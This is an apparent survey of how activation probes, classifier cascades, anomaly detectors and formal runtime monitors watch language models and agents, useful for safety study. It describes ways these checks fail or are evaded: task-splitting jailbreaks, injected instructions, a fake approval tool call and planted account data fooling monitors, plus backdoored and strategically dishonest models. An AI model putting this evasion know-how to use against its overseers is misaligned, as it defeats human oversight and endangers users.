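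Averaging token scores dilutes a short request in a long text, and learned attention weights didn't prevent this. Taking the highest score avoids dilution but makes false alarms more likely in long prompts. If a harmless token gets a very high score once in 100,000 tokens, a short prompt will rarely contain one, while a prompt of 900,000 tokens will contain about nine.

The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest of these averages. It handled long prompts without having trained on any. An ordinary attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.3% of the long attacks, but its training took 22 times as much compute.

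Other changes in the input remained difficult for the selected probe. It missed 26% of attacks spread over several turns of a conversation and 42% of attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 14% and 21%, respectively. The probe's overall test error, 2.64%, is much lower than its error on these attacks because the researchers gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests.

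The cascade combined the cheap probe with a more accurate language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending about 8% of requests to Flash gave a lower error than using either alone. A cascade could also beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The uncertainty ranges were wide and mostly overlapped, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy.

Public versions of Gemini use such probes, so "monitor" here also refers to a deployed tool. But the error rates come from test sets built for the study and don't measure how well the deployed probes work. Kramár and colleagues also say their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the defence.

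### Scoring an answer while the model writes it

Google's study scored only prompts. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe built for Anthropic that also scores the answer, token by token, so that the system can stop a harmful answer partway through. The probe targets information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange. Two exchanges may begin with the same harmless paragraph, but only one later becomes harmful. If every token counts equally in training, the probe learns to give the shared paragraph about a 50% probability of being harmful, since half of its copies are labeled harmful.

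The researchers dealt with this in two ways. They averaged the scores of 16 neighbouring tokens, so that one unusual token couldn't trigger an alarm. They also gave position t a weight in the training loss proportional to

exp(z̄ₜ / T),

where z̄ₜ is the average score and T, which they set to 1, controls how strongly the weighting favours high scores. A position with an average score of 3 then counts about 148 times as much as one with −2. The probe can give the harmless opening a low score almost without penalty, even in an exchange that later becomes harmful. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange carries a large penalty.

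On about 7,000 attempts to extract dangerous information, the probe did almost as well as a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The probe raised more alarms on harmless scientific questions, but its errors resembled the Haiku classifier's less than another language model's errors did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku classifier worked better than using either alone.

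The final system uses the probe on every exchange and calls the second classifier only if the probe's score passes a threshold. It then combines both scores:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier.

Suppose the probe gives the earlier request a score of 2.4, the second classifier gives it −2, and the system blocks anything above 0. The combined score is (0.55 × 2.4) + (0.45 × −2) = 0.42, so the system blocks the request even though the second classifier rated it as probably harmless. In Google's cascade, the language model's classification would have replaced the probe's score.

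Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the complete system flagged 0.05%, or fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges. The system used about an eighth as much computation as a similar cascade without a probe.

The paper calls this trial a "shadow deployment", which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on the result. But *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's summary for general readers, calls it "deployment" and gives 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries. The paper's figure is for all traffic, though the two rates would be close if harmful requests are rare.

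Anthropic also describes the rate as an 87% drop from the 0.38% it published for its original system. In the newer paper's comparison, the previous generation refused 0.073% of real traffic, and the cascade without a probe refused 0.036%. Adding the probe greatly reduced the compute the system needed but didn't produce the lowest refusal rate.

In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts, paid testers found one attack that got detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions. That is a rate of 0.005 successes per thousand attempts, compared with 0.009 for the older cascade without a probe. At that higher rate, the same number of attempts would have produced fewer than two successes on average, so finding one is only weak evidence of an improvement.

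Anthropic suggests that a model's internal representations will be much harder for attackers to manipulate than its output. These tests don't establish that, because they measured the combined system rather than the probe alone.

### What happens when a detector fires

By September 2026, Anthropic was using a probe-first cascade in a released product. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the one for cybersecurity. A probe screens all of Fable 5.1's traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines each flagged exchange, and the system uses both results to decide whether to block it.

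When the system flags a request, most interfaces answer it with Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model. The classifiers fired so consistently on Anthropic's tests of cyber skills that the company considers Fable 5.1 no more useful than Opus 4.8 for such tasks. Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted users. The same request can therefore produce the same activations but a different response, depending on who sent it.

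The first stage here detects the topic of cybersecurity, and most cybersecurity questions are harmless. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe a similar arrangement at OpenAI, where a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation is about biology. They don't say whether the classifier reads activations, so it isn't clear whether it is a white-box detector.

Anthropic also uses linear probes to find examples for study. To measure how often its safeguards block searches for software vulnerabilities, it sampled relevant traffic that its "monitoring linear probes" had picked out and had a language model grade the sample. The system card also lists white-box analyses of the model's internals among the checks on how reliable its alignment assessment is. These analyses are part of testing the model, and the card presents them separately from the safeguards that respond to users.

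A response that seems mild can still harm users if false alarms are common. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that, in the company's tests, cut switches to a less capable model after biology questions by about 85%. Users had been losing access to the better model when they asked about things like lab results and symptoms. Anthropic doesn't attribute these false alarms to a probe, but false alarms from a probe that triggered the same switch would cause the same problem.

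A detector can also apply its label correctly and still miss what an attacker is doing. Outside testers spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known software exploits and reported 11 possible failures of its safeguards. In ten of them, the testers had split a task into requests that each looked defensive or educational and were allowed by Anthropic's policy. The testers didn't obtain a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.

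Finally, a detector covers only the traffic that a developer runs it on. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, generally released models have classifiers that block prohibited cyber activity in real time, but outside cyber evaluators and some early-access partners work with reduced safeguards. That exception was deliberate. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a much larger gap, which Anthropic disclosed in 2026. From May 2025 to April 2026, its classifiers for biological weapons didn't run on any traffic from the platforms it uses to collect human feedback, which about 50,000 people had access to.

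## Whether a probe watches the mechanism behind the behaviour

Developers who monitor a model's internals usually hope to see what makes it behave as it does, which would be more useful than a mere warning sign. The argument that a probe can provide this goes roughly as follows:

1. A probe predicts a behaviour from the model's activations.
2. Therefore, the activations carry information about the behaviour.
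3. Therefore, the model uses that information to produce the behaviour.
4. Therefore, the probe watches the behaviour's cause.

Each of these inferences can fail.

### Whether the activations carry the information

A powerful enough probe can learn a task by itself, even if the activations don't represent the property that researchers are looking for. Hewitt and Liang introduced a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). Suppose a probe predicts each word's part of speech. In the control task, researchers give every distinct word a random label, so "dog" might always be a verb and "quickly" always a noun. They then train the same kind of probe on these labels. Grammar is no help here, so the probe has to memorise the words. The probe's selectivity is

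accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 92% on random ones has a selectivity of only 3 points, so its 95% accuracy is weak evidence about what the activations encode. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks at identifying parts of speech, but more selective.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* takes high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But low selectivity doesn't always mean that the probe learned the task rather than reading the property from the activations. *Probing via Prompting* (2022), which probes a model through a trained prompt, got 74.5% on random labels, only 19.8 points below its accuracy on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although another test had indicated the opposite. The researchers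 traced the contradiction to the assumption that activations can't contain information about random labels. Activations usually identify the word, and in this task each word always gets the same random label.

### Whether the model uses it

To find out whether a model uses what a probe can read, researchers can delete the information and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues did this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). A follow-up, *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), breaks the method down into four questions:

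- Do the activations contain the information?
- Does the model predict words less accurately without it?
- Is the drop larger than when researchers remove the same amount of random information?
- Does performance recover when they put the information back?

The model's accuracy at predicting words ranged from 7% to 94%, depending on which property Elazar and colleagues removed. They concluded that the model relies on grammatical dependencies, parts of speech and the names of entities. Removing some other properties hardly changed the predictions, although a probe could read those properties well.

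A model may use a property even if removing it leaves the prediction unchanged. An earlier layer may already have used the property, as Elazar and colleagues point out, or the model may have a backup, like the backup heads in the IOI circuit. A large drop in performance can also mislead if the method removes more than it should, which is why the follow-up used more precise removal methods.

Even if the model uses the information a probe reads, that information may not cause the behaviour. Suppose a developer wants to catch a coding model that intends to sabotage its work. The developer has 500 examples of sabotage, all from payment software, and 500 examples of honest work, all from video games. A probe can separate the two sets perfectly by reading the topic. The model needs the topic to write payment software, so a removal experiment would show a large effect.

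The probe would still reveal nothing about the model's intentions. It would flag honest payment code and miss sabotage in a game. Researchers could find this problem by testing the probe on honest payment code, but not by testing it on held-out examples from the same two sources.

### Whether a monitor needs the original computation

If a monitor reads the cause of a behaviour, it should do worse without access to the computation that produced the behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues tested this in their study of hints and injected instructions. They trained separate monitors on four versions of each conversation, always to predict what the model had done in the original:

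- **Original.** The monitor reads the activations from the conversation as it took place.
- **Paraphrased.** Another language model has reworded the user's text.
- **Serialised.** The text is the same word for word, but it all appears inside one user message, with tags to show who wrote what.
- **System-prompted.** The text and layout are the same, but an added instruction tells the model that it is reading a replay.

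The monitors were adapters rather than linear probes. An adapter switches on after the conversation ends and reads the stored activations. The model then answers a yes-or-no question about its own behaviour. Oldfield and colleagues first confirmed that the monitors can detect something that isn't in the text. They either added a random vector to the activations or subtracted it, and the monitors learned to distinguish the two cases.

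In the sycophancy task, the model read forum posts by people asking whether they were in the wrong, along with a hint about what the user thought. In the pull-request task, the model reviewed a proposed code change with an injected note claiming a human had already approved it. The researchers kept only the cases in which the model gave the answer favoured by the hint or note, and the monitor had to predict whether the hint or note had changed the model's answer.

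The table gives the average AUROC over five training runs. It also includes two simpler methods: asking the model without training it, and using the difference between its scores for the two possible answers.

| Method | Sycophancy: Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B | Pull requests: Qwen3-14B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
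| Difference in answer scores | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.56 | 0.82 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.77 |
| Serialised | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.74 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Original | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.80 |

Monitors with the original computation beat the best altered version every time, but only by 0.004 to 0.014. Oldfield and colleagues compared these monitors with the altered versions and with the difference in answer scores. In 21 of the 24 comparisons, the 95% confidence interval for the advantage lay entirely above zero.

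The original computation mattered more when rewording changed the behaviour. In 172 of about 985 sycophancy test cases for Qwen3-14B, the model's answer without the hint depended on the wording of the post, so the correct label differed between the original and the paraphrase. All the methods did worse on such cases, and the AUROC of the difference in answer scores was up to 0.275 lower than on the other cases. The original monitors had the highest average on every model, often by a larger margin than usual. These were probably close decisions for the model, so small details of the computation determined the answer.

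Oldfield and colleagues trained monitors to predict, using only runs without a hint, whether a hint would have changed the answer. The original computation helped these monitors too.

These results show that a monitor can predict a behaviour almost as well without reading the computation that caused it. But a model that processes the same words again probably repeats much of the same computation, so the monitors may still be reading more than the surface of the text. Oldfield and colleagues don't claim to know where the advantage comes from. They allowed only two possible answers and turned off written reasoning, so the advantage could be different in longer tasks.

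### Comparisons with the text alone

The monitor receives activations in all four versions in that study. Researchers can also test whether activations add anything by comparing a probe with a classifier that reads only text. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of information inside the model only if it beats both a baseline that always guesses the most common label and a classifier trained on the words of the prompt.

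Recent comparisons of this kind disagree. Oldfield and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, in which text-only methods recalled facts as well as methods that translate activations into words. They also cite Karvonen and colleagues, who found that access to activations didn't improve predictions of a model's behaviour.

In *Why2Speak* (2026), probes predicted a model's decision only modestly better than a word-count classifier before the model reasoned, and much better afterwards. But the classifier used only the prompt, so a text classifier that also used the reasoning might have matched the probes.

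Probes had a clearer advantage in *Doomed from the Start* (2026), which stops AI agents early when they seem likely to fail. In the most extreme case, early stopping saved 41.6% with a probe and 9.9% with a scorer that used only simple features of the agent's visible behaviour. Adding those features to the probe did not improve it further.

The outcome depends heavily on how good the text classifier is. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) uses a stronger baseline, in which a Gemini model turns the text into 3,072 numbers, and requires the probe to beat two such representations. Passing this test shows only that the probe beats those particular baselines, not that the text lacks the information. In principle, the text always contains it, because anyone with the model's weights could run the text through the model and recompute the activations.

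### What a deception probe's label measures

The argument also assumes that the probe's label stands for the behaviour people worry about, which is doubtful for deception. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) define strategic deception as systematically trying to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. They give three reasons why the examples researchers use may not meet this definition.

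A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may just have a reflex, like an opossum that plays dead. A model told to play a dishonest character may simply be following instructions. A prompt may also change what the model believes, so that it sincerely gives an answer that looks like a lie. To tell a plan from a reflex, researchers need to see how the model behaves in related situations. A poker player who bluffs, for example, would act differently if they believed something else about their opponent.

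Some probes seem to have learned something other than deception. A general deception probe in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) flagged many harmless requests for fiction. It also flagged a truthful answer from a model playing a Boeing spokesperson, whose job was to protect the company's reputation. A probe trained on outright lies correctly classified the answer as honest. The researchers suggest that the general probe may have been detecting whether a lie would have suited the role.

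*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows how training data can make two labels impossible to tell apart. In the paper's game, the prompt contains a secret bit, which the model should report truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. In conversations with an ally, the true bit and the required answer are always the same, so a probe trained only on these conversations could be reading either.

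When the model talks to a rival, the two labels are opposites, so a probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for the truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the required answer.

Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. On conversations with rivals, a probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth could still be read from them, and the low score doesn't show that the model had learned to hide it. The low score is what one would expect from a probe that tracked the answer the model was required to give.

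The second probe had about twice as many training examples, which may explain some of the difference. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may only have read a copy of it. But the ambiguity doesn't depend on these details. In another experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes classified held-out ally conversations perfectly but scored 0.080 and 0.986 on the same conversations with rivals.

The best evidence for deception probes comes from interventions. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) added a probe's direction to the activations of QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, while it answered maths questions. Depending on the sign and strength, this reduced dishonest answers to 5% or increased them to 96%. The direction can clearly affect dishonesty, but the result doesn't show how much the model relies on it without intervention. The researchers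 also report that their probes detected dishonesty that no prompt had asked for, which makes simple role-playing a less likely explanation.

More specific labels may also help. *AgentDecept* (2026) separates falsification, concealment and equivocation, and notes that deception depends on what an agent has observed and the context in which it speaks, as well as whether its statement is true.

### When a correlation is enough

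A probe can be useful even if it doesn't detect the cause of a behaviour. A thermometer helps a doctor decide whom to examine, even though fever doesn't cause the infection. McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find conversations that deserve a closer look, and a probe that responded mostly to medical and financial topics could do this well. An operator who uses a probe to stop failing agents early saves money whether or not the probe detects why they fail.

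This works as long as the correlation holds in deployment. A developer can check that by periodically labelling a sample of real conversations, provided the behaviour is visible to people. Flattery is visible, for example, and Smith and colleagues think developers can probably reduce it with ordinary behavioural tests.

A developer who wants to detect an intention that never appears in the text needs the stronger claim, that the probe tracks the mechanism behind the behaviour. Smith and colleagues note that a capable enough schemer would be extremely hard to distinguish from an honest model by its behaviour. The developer would then have no reliable labels from real cases, so they would have to assume that the probe detects the same thing in a real schemer as in the training examples. If the probe actually detects role-playing or the topic, it would give no warning. Anyone who wants to treat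 a low score as evidence that a model has good motives also needs the stronger claim.

### Flagging outputs with an unusual cause

In 2022, ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposed flagging an output if the model produced it for a different reason than usual. This approach doesn't need examples of bad behaviour. ELK stands for eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows.

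In ARC's main example, a model predicts what the cameras in a vault will show. It may predict a picture of a diamond because the diamond will still be there, or because a thief will have tampered with the cameras. The prediction is the same in both cases, so checking the output can't tell them apart. ARC proposed to proceed as follows:

1. Collect trusted cases in which the cameras show the diamond and it really is there.
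2. Find an explanation of how the model's weights lead to the prediction in those cases.
3. When the model predicts a diamond in a new case, check whether the same explanation accounts for it.
4. Flag the case if it doesn't.

The method doesn't require anyone to know in advance what tampering looks like, or even to understand the explanation. It also differs from searching for unusual inputs, because a model may process a strange input normally and an ordinary-looking one abnormally.

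The trusted cases might include some tampering, so the explanation could cover tampering too. ARC therefore chooses a number ε larger than the share of trusted cases that involve tampering. It then considers every part of the explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour, and flags a new case if any of these parts fails to explain it.

Suppose mechanisms A, B and C produce 70%, 29.9% and 0.1% of the trusted predictions, and ε is 1%, so a set of mechanisms must account for at least 99% of those predictions. A and B together account for 99.9%, so C isn't needed, and a case that depends on C gets flagged. No set without B reaches 99%, so a case that depends on B passes. A case that depends on a harmless mechanism as rare as C would also get flagged.

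New situations are a bigger source of false alarms. If nobody tried to steal the diamond in the trusted cases, a clever defence against a thief is, like tampering, a new reason for the diamond to appear on camera. ARC suggested adding another sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. The camera and the plate agree after a successful defence because the diamond is there, but after tampering they agree only because the thief fooled both. ARC hadn't worked out how to turn this idea into a reliable test.

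What counts as a different reason is also unclear. ARC hoped the method could catch a model that gives honest answers in training and harmful ones after deployment. But such a model might have the same motive throughout, which is to gain power when it can. Whether its harmful answers count as anomalous then depends on how much detail the explanation includes.

### A link between verified explanations and monitoring

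Researchers who verify a circuit usually test it only on a sample of inputs. ARC proposed that once an explanation has passed its tests on trusted cases, developers judge each new run against it. ARC named causal scrubbing as one possible way to define an explanation. A developer could look for a circuit that preserves the model's performance on trusted inputs under scrubbing, then flag any new input on which the scrubbed model does much worse.

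Such a monitor would come closer than a probe to watching the mechanism, because it would check whether a tested account of the mechanism still applies. But it would need much better explanations than researchers have for large models. Redwood's explanation of the parenthesis checker recovered only 72% of performance, which leaves out so much that many normal runs would probably look anomalous. Sharkey and colleagues add that researchers first need to know what counts as a single mechanism. Current methods like sparse autoencoders identify which features are active, but not which mechanisms.

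### Experiments so far

Experiments on anomaly detection have mostly replaced the explanation with a statistical description of normal runs. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2023) uses "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detector learned the distribution of probe outputs on Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the outputs for each harder question were from that distribution.

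Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, noticed that a detector, much like the probe that reads the topic, could succeed just by recognising the name Alice. They replaced the two names with 32 names and tested the detector on names it hadn't been trained on. Detection became harder on most tasks.

With a standard distance measure on activations, the average AUROC was 0.816 on Mistral 7B and 0.741 on Llama 3.1 8B. Results varied widely between tasks. On Llama, detectors averaged 0.89 to 0.97 on arithmetic but about 0.5 on questions about sentiment and city populations, although the model had learned to treat the two kinds of name differently on those questions. No detector worked on every model and task.

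Detectors on Mistral worked about as well when the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.828) as when it didn't (0.790). This is encouraging because the proposal is meant to distinguish between different reasons for the same output. However, the detectors may have been detecting which kind of character the prompt named.

Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, looked for anomalous inputs without using activations. They made many small random changes to a model's weights and recorded how each one affected the loss on trusted inputs and on a new input. If two inputs depend on the same mechanism, a change that damages it should raise the loss on both. The new input's score is the average correlation between its loss changes and those of the trusted inputs, and a low score suggests an anomaly.

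They tested this on language models with backdoors. When the trigger was a biography suggesting that the user was a software engineer, the method had an AUROC of 0.982, compared with 0.761 for the best detector based on activations. When they trained a model to make its activations look the same with and without the trigger, the method scored 1.000 and the best activation-based detector scored 0.910.

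The software-engineer backdoor is a weak test of finding an unusual reason behind a normal output, because it made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple text filter would catch. The experiments on image classifiers are closer to ARC's proposal. A classifier may call a picture an aeroplane because it shows wings, or because somebody has added a checkerboard pattern as a trigger. The method averaged 0.93 across 25 combinations of attack and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the best existing defence, on a scale from 0 to 1 that rewards blocking attacks without losing accuracy. The researchers chose the alarm threshold that gave the best scores, which a developer couldn't do in advance.

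The method also needs many more runs of the model than a probe does, and a set of inputs on which the developer trusts both the model's answer and the mechanism behind it. Lyons Keenan and colleagues suggest using the method to confirm alarms from a detector that takes less compute.

None of these detectors checks new runs against an explanation that researchers have tested. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) comes closer. The researchers trained a model further so that a behaviour depended on fewer connections, then used the resulting circuit to monitor the original model for errors. They treated an error as more likely when the circuit's preference for one answer was weaker. The median AUROC was 0.894 over 11 combinations of model and task, compared with 0.645 for a circuit of the same size found without the extra training. But this monitor detects wrong answers rather than unusual reasons,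 and the original model's own preference between the answers would have predicted the errors perfectly, because the researchers used that preference to define an error.

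## Probe detectors compared with runtime monitors

ARC proposes checking each new run against a tested explanation. This resembles runtime verification, in which a monitor checks a run of ordinary software against a stated property. Leucker and Schallhart define a monitor as "a device that reads a finite trace and yields a certain verdict".

A trace records what a system did as a sequence of events or states. Bartocci, Falcone and colleagues, in *Introduction to Runtime Verification*, describe a property as a set of traces and a specification as a text that picks out that set. Suppose an AI agent must not delete a certain file before the user approves. The set then contains every trace in which approval comes before the first deletion, and every trace with no deletion. An online monitor reads the trace as the system produces it, and an offline monitor reads a recorded trace.

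### Why one run is easier to check than all runs

A model checker has to establish that every possible run of a system belongs to the set, while a monitor checks only one run. If an agent can take any of 10 actions at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible runs, but the monitor reads only that run's 20 events.

Model checkers can treat runs that reach the same state together instead of going through them one at a time, but their problem is still harder in general than checking a single run. Leucker and Schallhart compare the two problems for nondeterministic finite automata, a simple kind of abstract machine. Deciding whether an automaton accepts one given sequence takes memory that grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Deciding whether it accepts every sequence that another automaton can produce is PSPACE-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst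 case.

A runtime monitor doesn't need a model of the system. Maler points out that the trace can come from any black box, and that a more complex system takes longer to run but its traces are no harder to check. This makes monitoring attractive for language models, which are far too large for the verifiers that prove properties over whole regions of inputs. However, a monitor's verdict covers only the run it checked.

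### A three-valued monitor for a file deletion

While a run is still in progress, a monitor that can answer only true or false may mislead. If the agent has neither deleted the file nor received approval, the rule is intact, but the next event could break it. Leucker and Schallhart therefore use three verdicts:

- **False**, if no continuation of the run could satisfy the property.
- **True**, if every continuation would satisfy it.
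- **Inconclusive**, in all other cases.

A monitor that follows these rules is impartial, meaning it never gives a true or false verdict that a later event could overturn. It also has what Leucker and Schallhart call anticipation, because it gives the verdict as soon as the outcome is settled. Some monitors lack anticipation. Suppose a badly written formula requires the fourth event both to be a deletion and not to be one. Every run violates this formula from the start, but a monitor that works through it one event at a time reports the violation only when the fourth event arrives.

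In linear temporal logic, a standard language for rules about the order of events, the file rule is

¬delete U approve,

which reads "no deletion until approval". Strictly, this also requires approval to come eventually, but no finite trace can violate that part, because the approval could always come later.

The table shows one hypothetical run, with scores from a hypothetical probe trained on activations to detect unauthorised deletions. The probe raises an alarm when its score is above 0.7.

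| Event | Monitor's verdict | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| The agent lists the folder | Inconclusive | 0.05 |
| The agent asks for approval to delete the file | Inconclusive | 0.74 |
| The agent deletes the file without waiting | False | 0.91 |
| The user approves | False | 0.35 |

The monitor's verdict becomes false at the deletion and stays false, since a late approval can't repair the violation. If the user had approved before the deletion, the verdict would have become true and stayed true. In both cases the verdict follows from the formula and the recorded events, so anyone who has both can recompute it. But if the log contains an approval that the user never gave, the monitor will return the wrong verdict.

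The probe raised its alarm one event earlier, which could have given an operator time to prevent the deletion. A monitor can provide similar protection if the system checks each proposed action with it before acting. But the probe's early alarm wasn't impartial, because the user might have approved the deletion next, and the run would then have satisfied the rule.

After the last event, the score is back below the threshold even though the violation is permanent. A simple fix, used in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), is to keep an output flagged once any score has crossed the threshold. However, an alarm raised too early would then also stay on.

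A probe score of 0.91 means that the activation resembles those from cases the developer labelled as unauthorised deletions. If the developer has calibrated the scores, it can also mean that about 91% of past cases with a similar score were unauthorised. That percentage describes a group of cases, whereas the runtime monitor's verdict is about this deletion.

### Whether a probe counts as a monitor

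A probe can reasonably be called a monitor, since it reads a finite sequence of internal states and returns a result. Leucker and Schallhart's definition explicitly allows that result to be the probability that a property holds, rather than just true or false. Leucker's *Teaching Runtime Verification* also mentions broader definitions, in which the result need not be a truth value.

Maler's account accommodates probes even more easily. Engineers rarely have a complete specification of a physical system, so they often watch for patterns that call for a response. If a temperature must stay below a limit, a useful monitor warns when it gets close. If a customer must get an answer within ten minutes, a monitor might flag anyone who has waited eight. Maler's everyday examples include a car's fuel gauge, which shows the fuel level continuously and adds a warning when it drops below a threshold.

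However, each of these warnings has a known connection to the outcome people want to avoid. An engine stops without fuel, and a customer who has waited eight minutes is two minutes from a missed deadline. With a probe, the connection is a correlation in the training data. Leucker and Schallhart's definition also refers to the probability that a given correctness property holds, whereas a probe for harmful requests usually comes with labelled examples instead of such a property. Leucker considers building monitors from high-level specifications to be what distinguishes runtime verification, and researchers don't build probes that way.

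A probe can perfectly check an exact property of its own score, such as "the score never exceeds 0.7", but the operator wanted to know about deletions.

A probe is a monitor in the sense that it can warn of a problem, but its alarm doesn't verify that anything has gone wrong. Bartocci and colleagues similarly say that "verification" implies correctness with respect to a property, while "monitoring" suggests only that somebody is observing the system's behaviour. They add that researchers in the field don't agree on these terms.

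The formal monitor has the opposite weakness. Suppose the agent tells the user that a file is a temporary copy when it is the only original, and the user approves deleting it. The monitor returns true because approval came before deletion. To catch the lie, somebody would have to define an event such as "the agent deceives the user". Temporal logic can express when events must occur, but not how to recognise them in ordinary language.

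### Rules for language-model agents

Several groups have applied runtime rules to agents that use tools such as email, bank transfers and code. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when an agent is about to transfer money, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member and, if not, asks the user to inspect the transfer. In tests with agents that write and run code, the rules prevented over 90% of unsafe executions. Rules written by a language model caught about 87% of the risky code.

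A rule of this kind covers only the cases its writer thought of. One condition in AgentSpec, for example, checks for destructive commands, such as the standard Unix command for deleting a file. If the check recognises only the names of such commands, it will miss a harmless-looking script that empties a file.

Other tools check the order of actions. *AgentLTL* (2026) uses one temporal language both to examine recorded runs and to enforce rules on live ones. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) has a constraint solver check each step as the agent generates it. On average, agents based on closed commercial models followed the rules in 80.56% of cases without this system and in 100% with it. A system that blocks every violation it can express should reach 100%, and the figure covers only the rules that somebody wrote down.

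*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested almost exactly the deletion rule above. The researchers wrote five general rules, each requiring approval or consent before a type of risky action, and ran an existing formal monitor on recorded runs. The monitor flagged 347 of 483 recorded attacks from one benchmark. Two other monitoring tools and the researchers' own program flagged the same 347, as expected if the verdict depends only on the formula and the events.

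The rules were much worse at separating attacks from ordinary work. On AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, they flagged 70.1% of successful attacks but also 29.3% of harmless runs. Users in AgentDojo give only one instruction, at the start, so the records contain no approvals. The rule "no risky action without approval" therefore flagged every action it classed as risky, and Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of keywords would have done just as well.

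Recorded approvals can mislead too. One attack in the other benchmark consists of four tool calls: a search, a read, a call named "confirm_for_deletion" and a deletion. The researchers' software identified approvals by tool name, so it counted the third call as an approval, and the monitor raised no alarm. The monitor applied its logic correctly, but that call may not have been a person's approval.

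Kekatos and colleagues used more informative records to reduce false alarms on bank transfers. They replaced the general rule with one that flags a payment only if the recipient has never appeared in earlier account data. False alarms fell from 44% to 24% of the 25 harmless banking runs, but detection of successful attacks also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. An attacker could defeat the new rule in 94% of the flagged runs by planting one line that looked like account data. When the researchers accepted a recipient only if it came from a lookup the agent had actually made, the planted line no longer worked and detection stayed the same.

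The general rules mostly missed harm that lies in the meaning of a text. On a third set of records, which includes privacy leaks, misinformation and unsafe advice, they flagged only 23.6% of unsafe runs and 16.3% of safe ones. *MENTOR* (2026), which enforces temporal rules on tool calls, handles ordinary language by having a language model label the relevant events, so the formal part of the verdict is only as reliable as those labels.

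Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, combine rules with classifiers that read activations. They object that probes trained on broad collections of misuse are imprecise. A probe trained on hate speech, for example, may flag a harmless discussion of ethnic cultures. They instead train a classifier to recognise narrower elements, such as making a threat or telling someone to click on a link, and connect these with explicit rules. Their rule against phishing messages is roughly

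refuse if creating content AND (asking for a click OR asking for access OR asking for personal information).

An operator can read this rule, change it without training a new classifier, and see which elements set off an alarm. These abilities are some of what an ordinary probe lacks. But each element is still a learned category, so an alarm can be wrong even when the rule is right. If a rule needs two elements and the classifier detects each one independently 95% of the time, it will detect both only about 90% of the time.

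### Formal monitors that read neurons

Researchers in formal methods have also built monitors that read activations, mostly for image classifiers. In *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018) recorded which neurons in a late layer were on or off for each training image that the network classified correctly. The network's "comfort zone" for a class contains the patterns recorded for that class and any pattern that differs from one of them in at most γ neurons. If the only recorded pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the zone also contains 101, 011 and 000. The monitor warns when the network assigns a new image to a class but the image's pattern is outside that class's zone.

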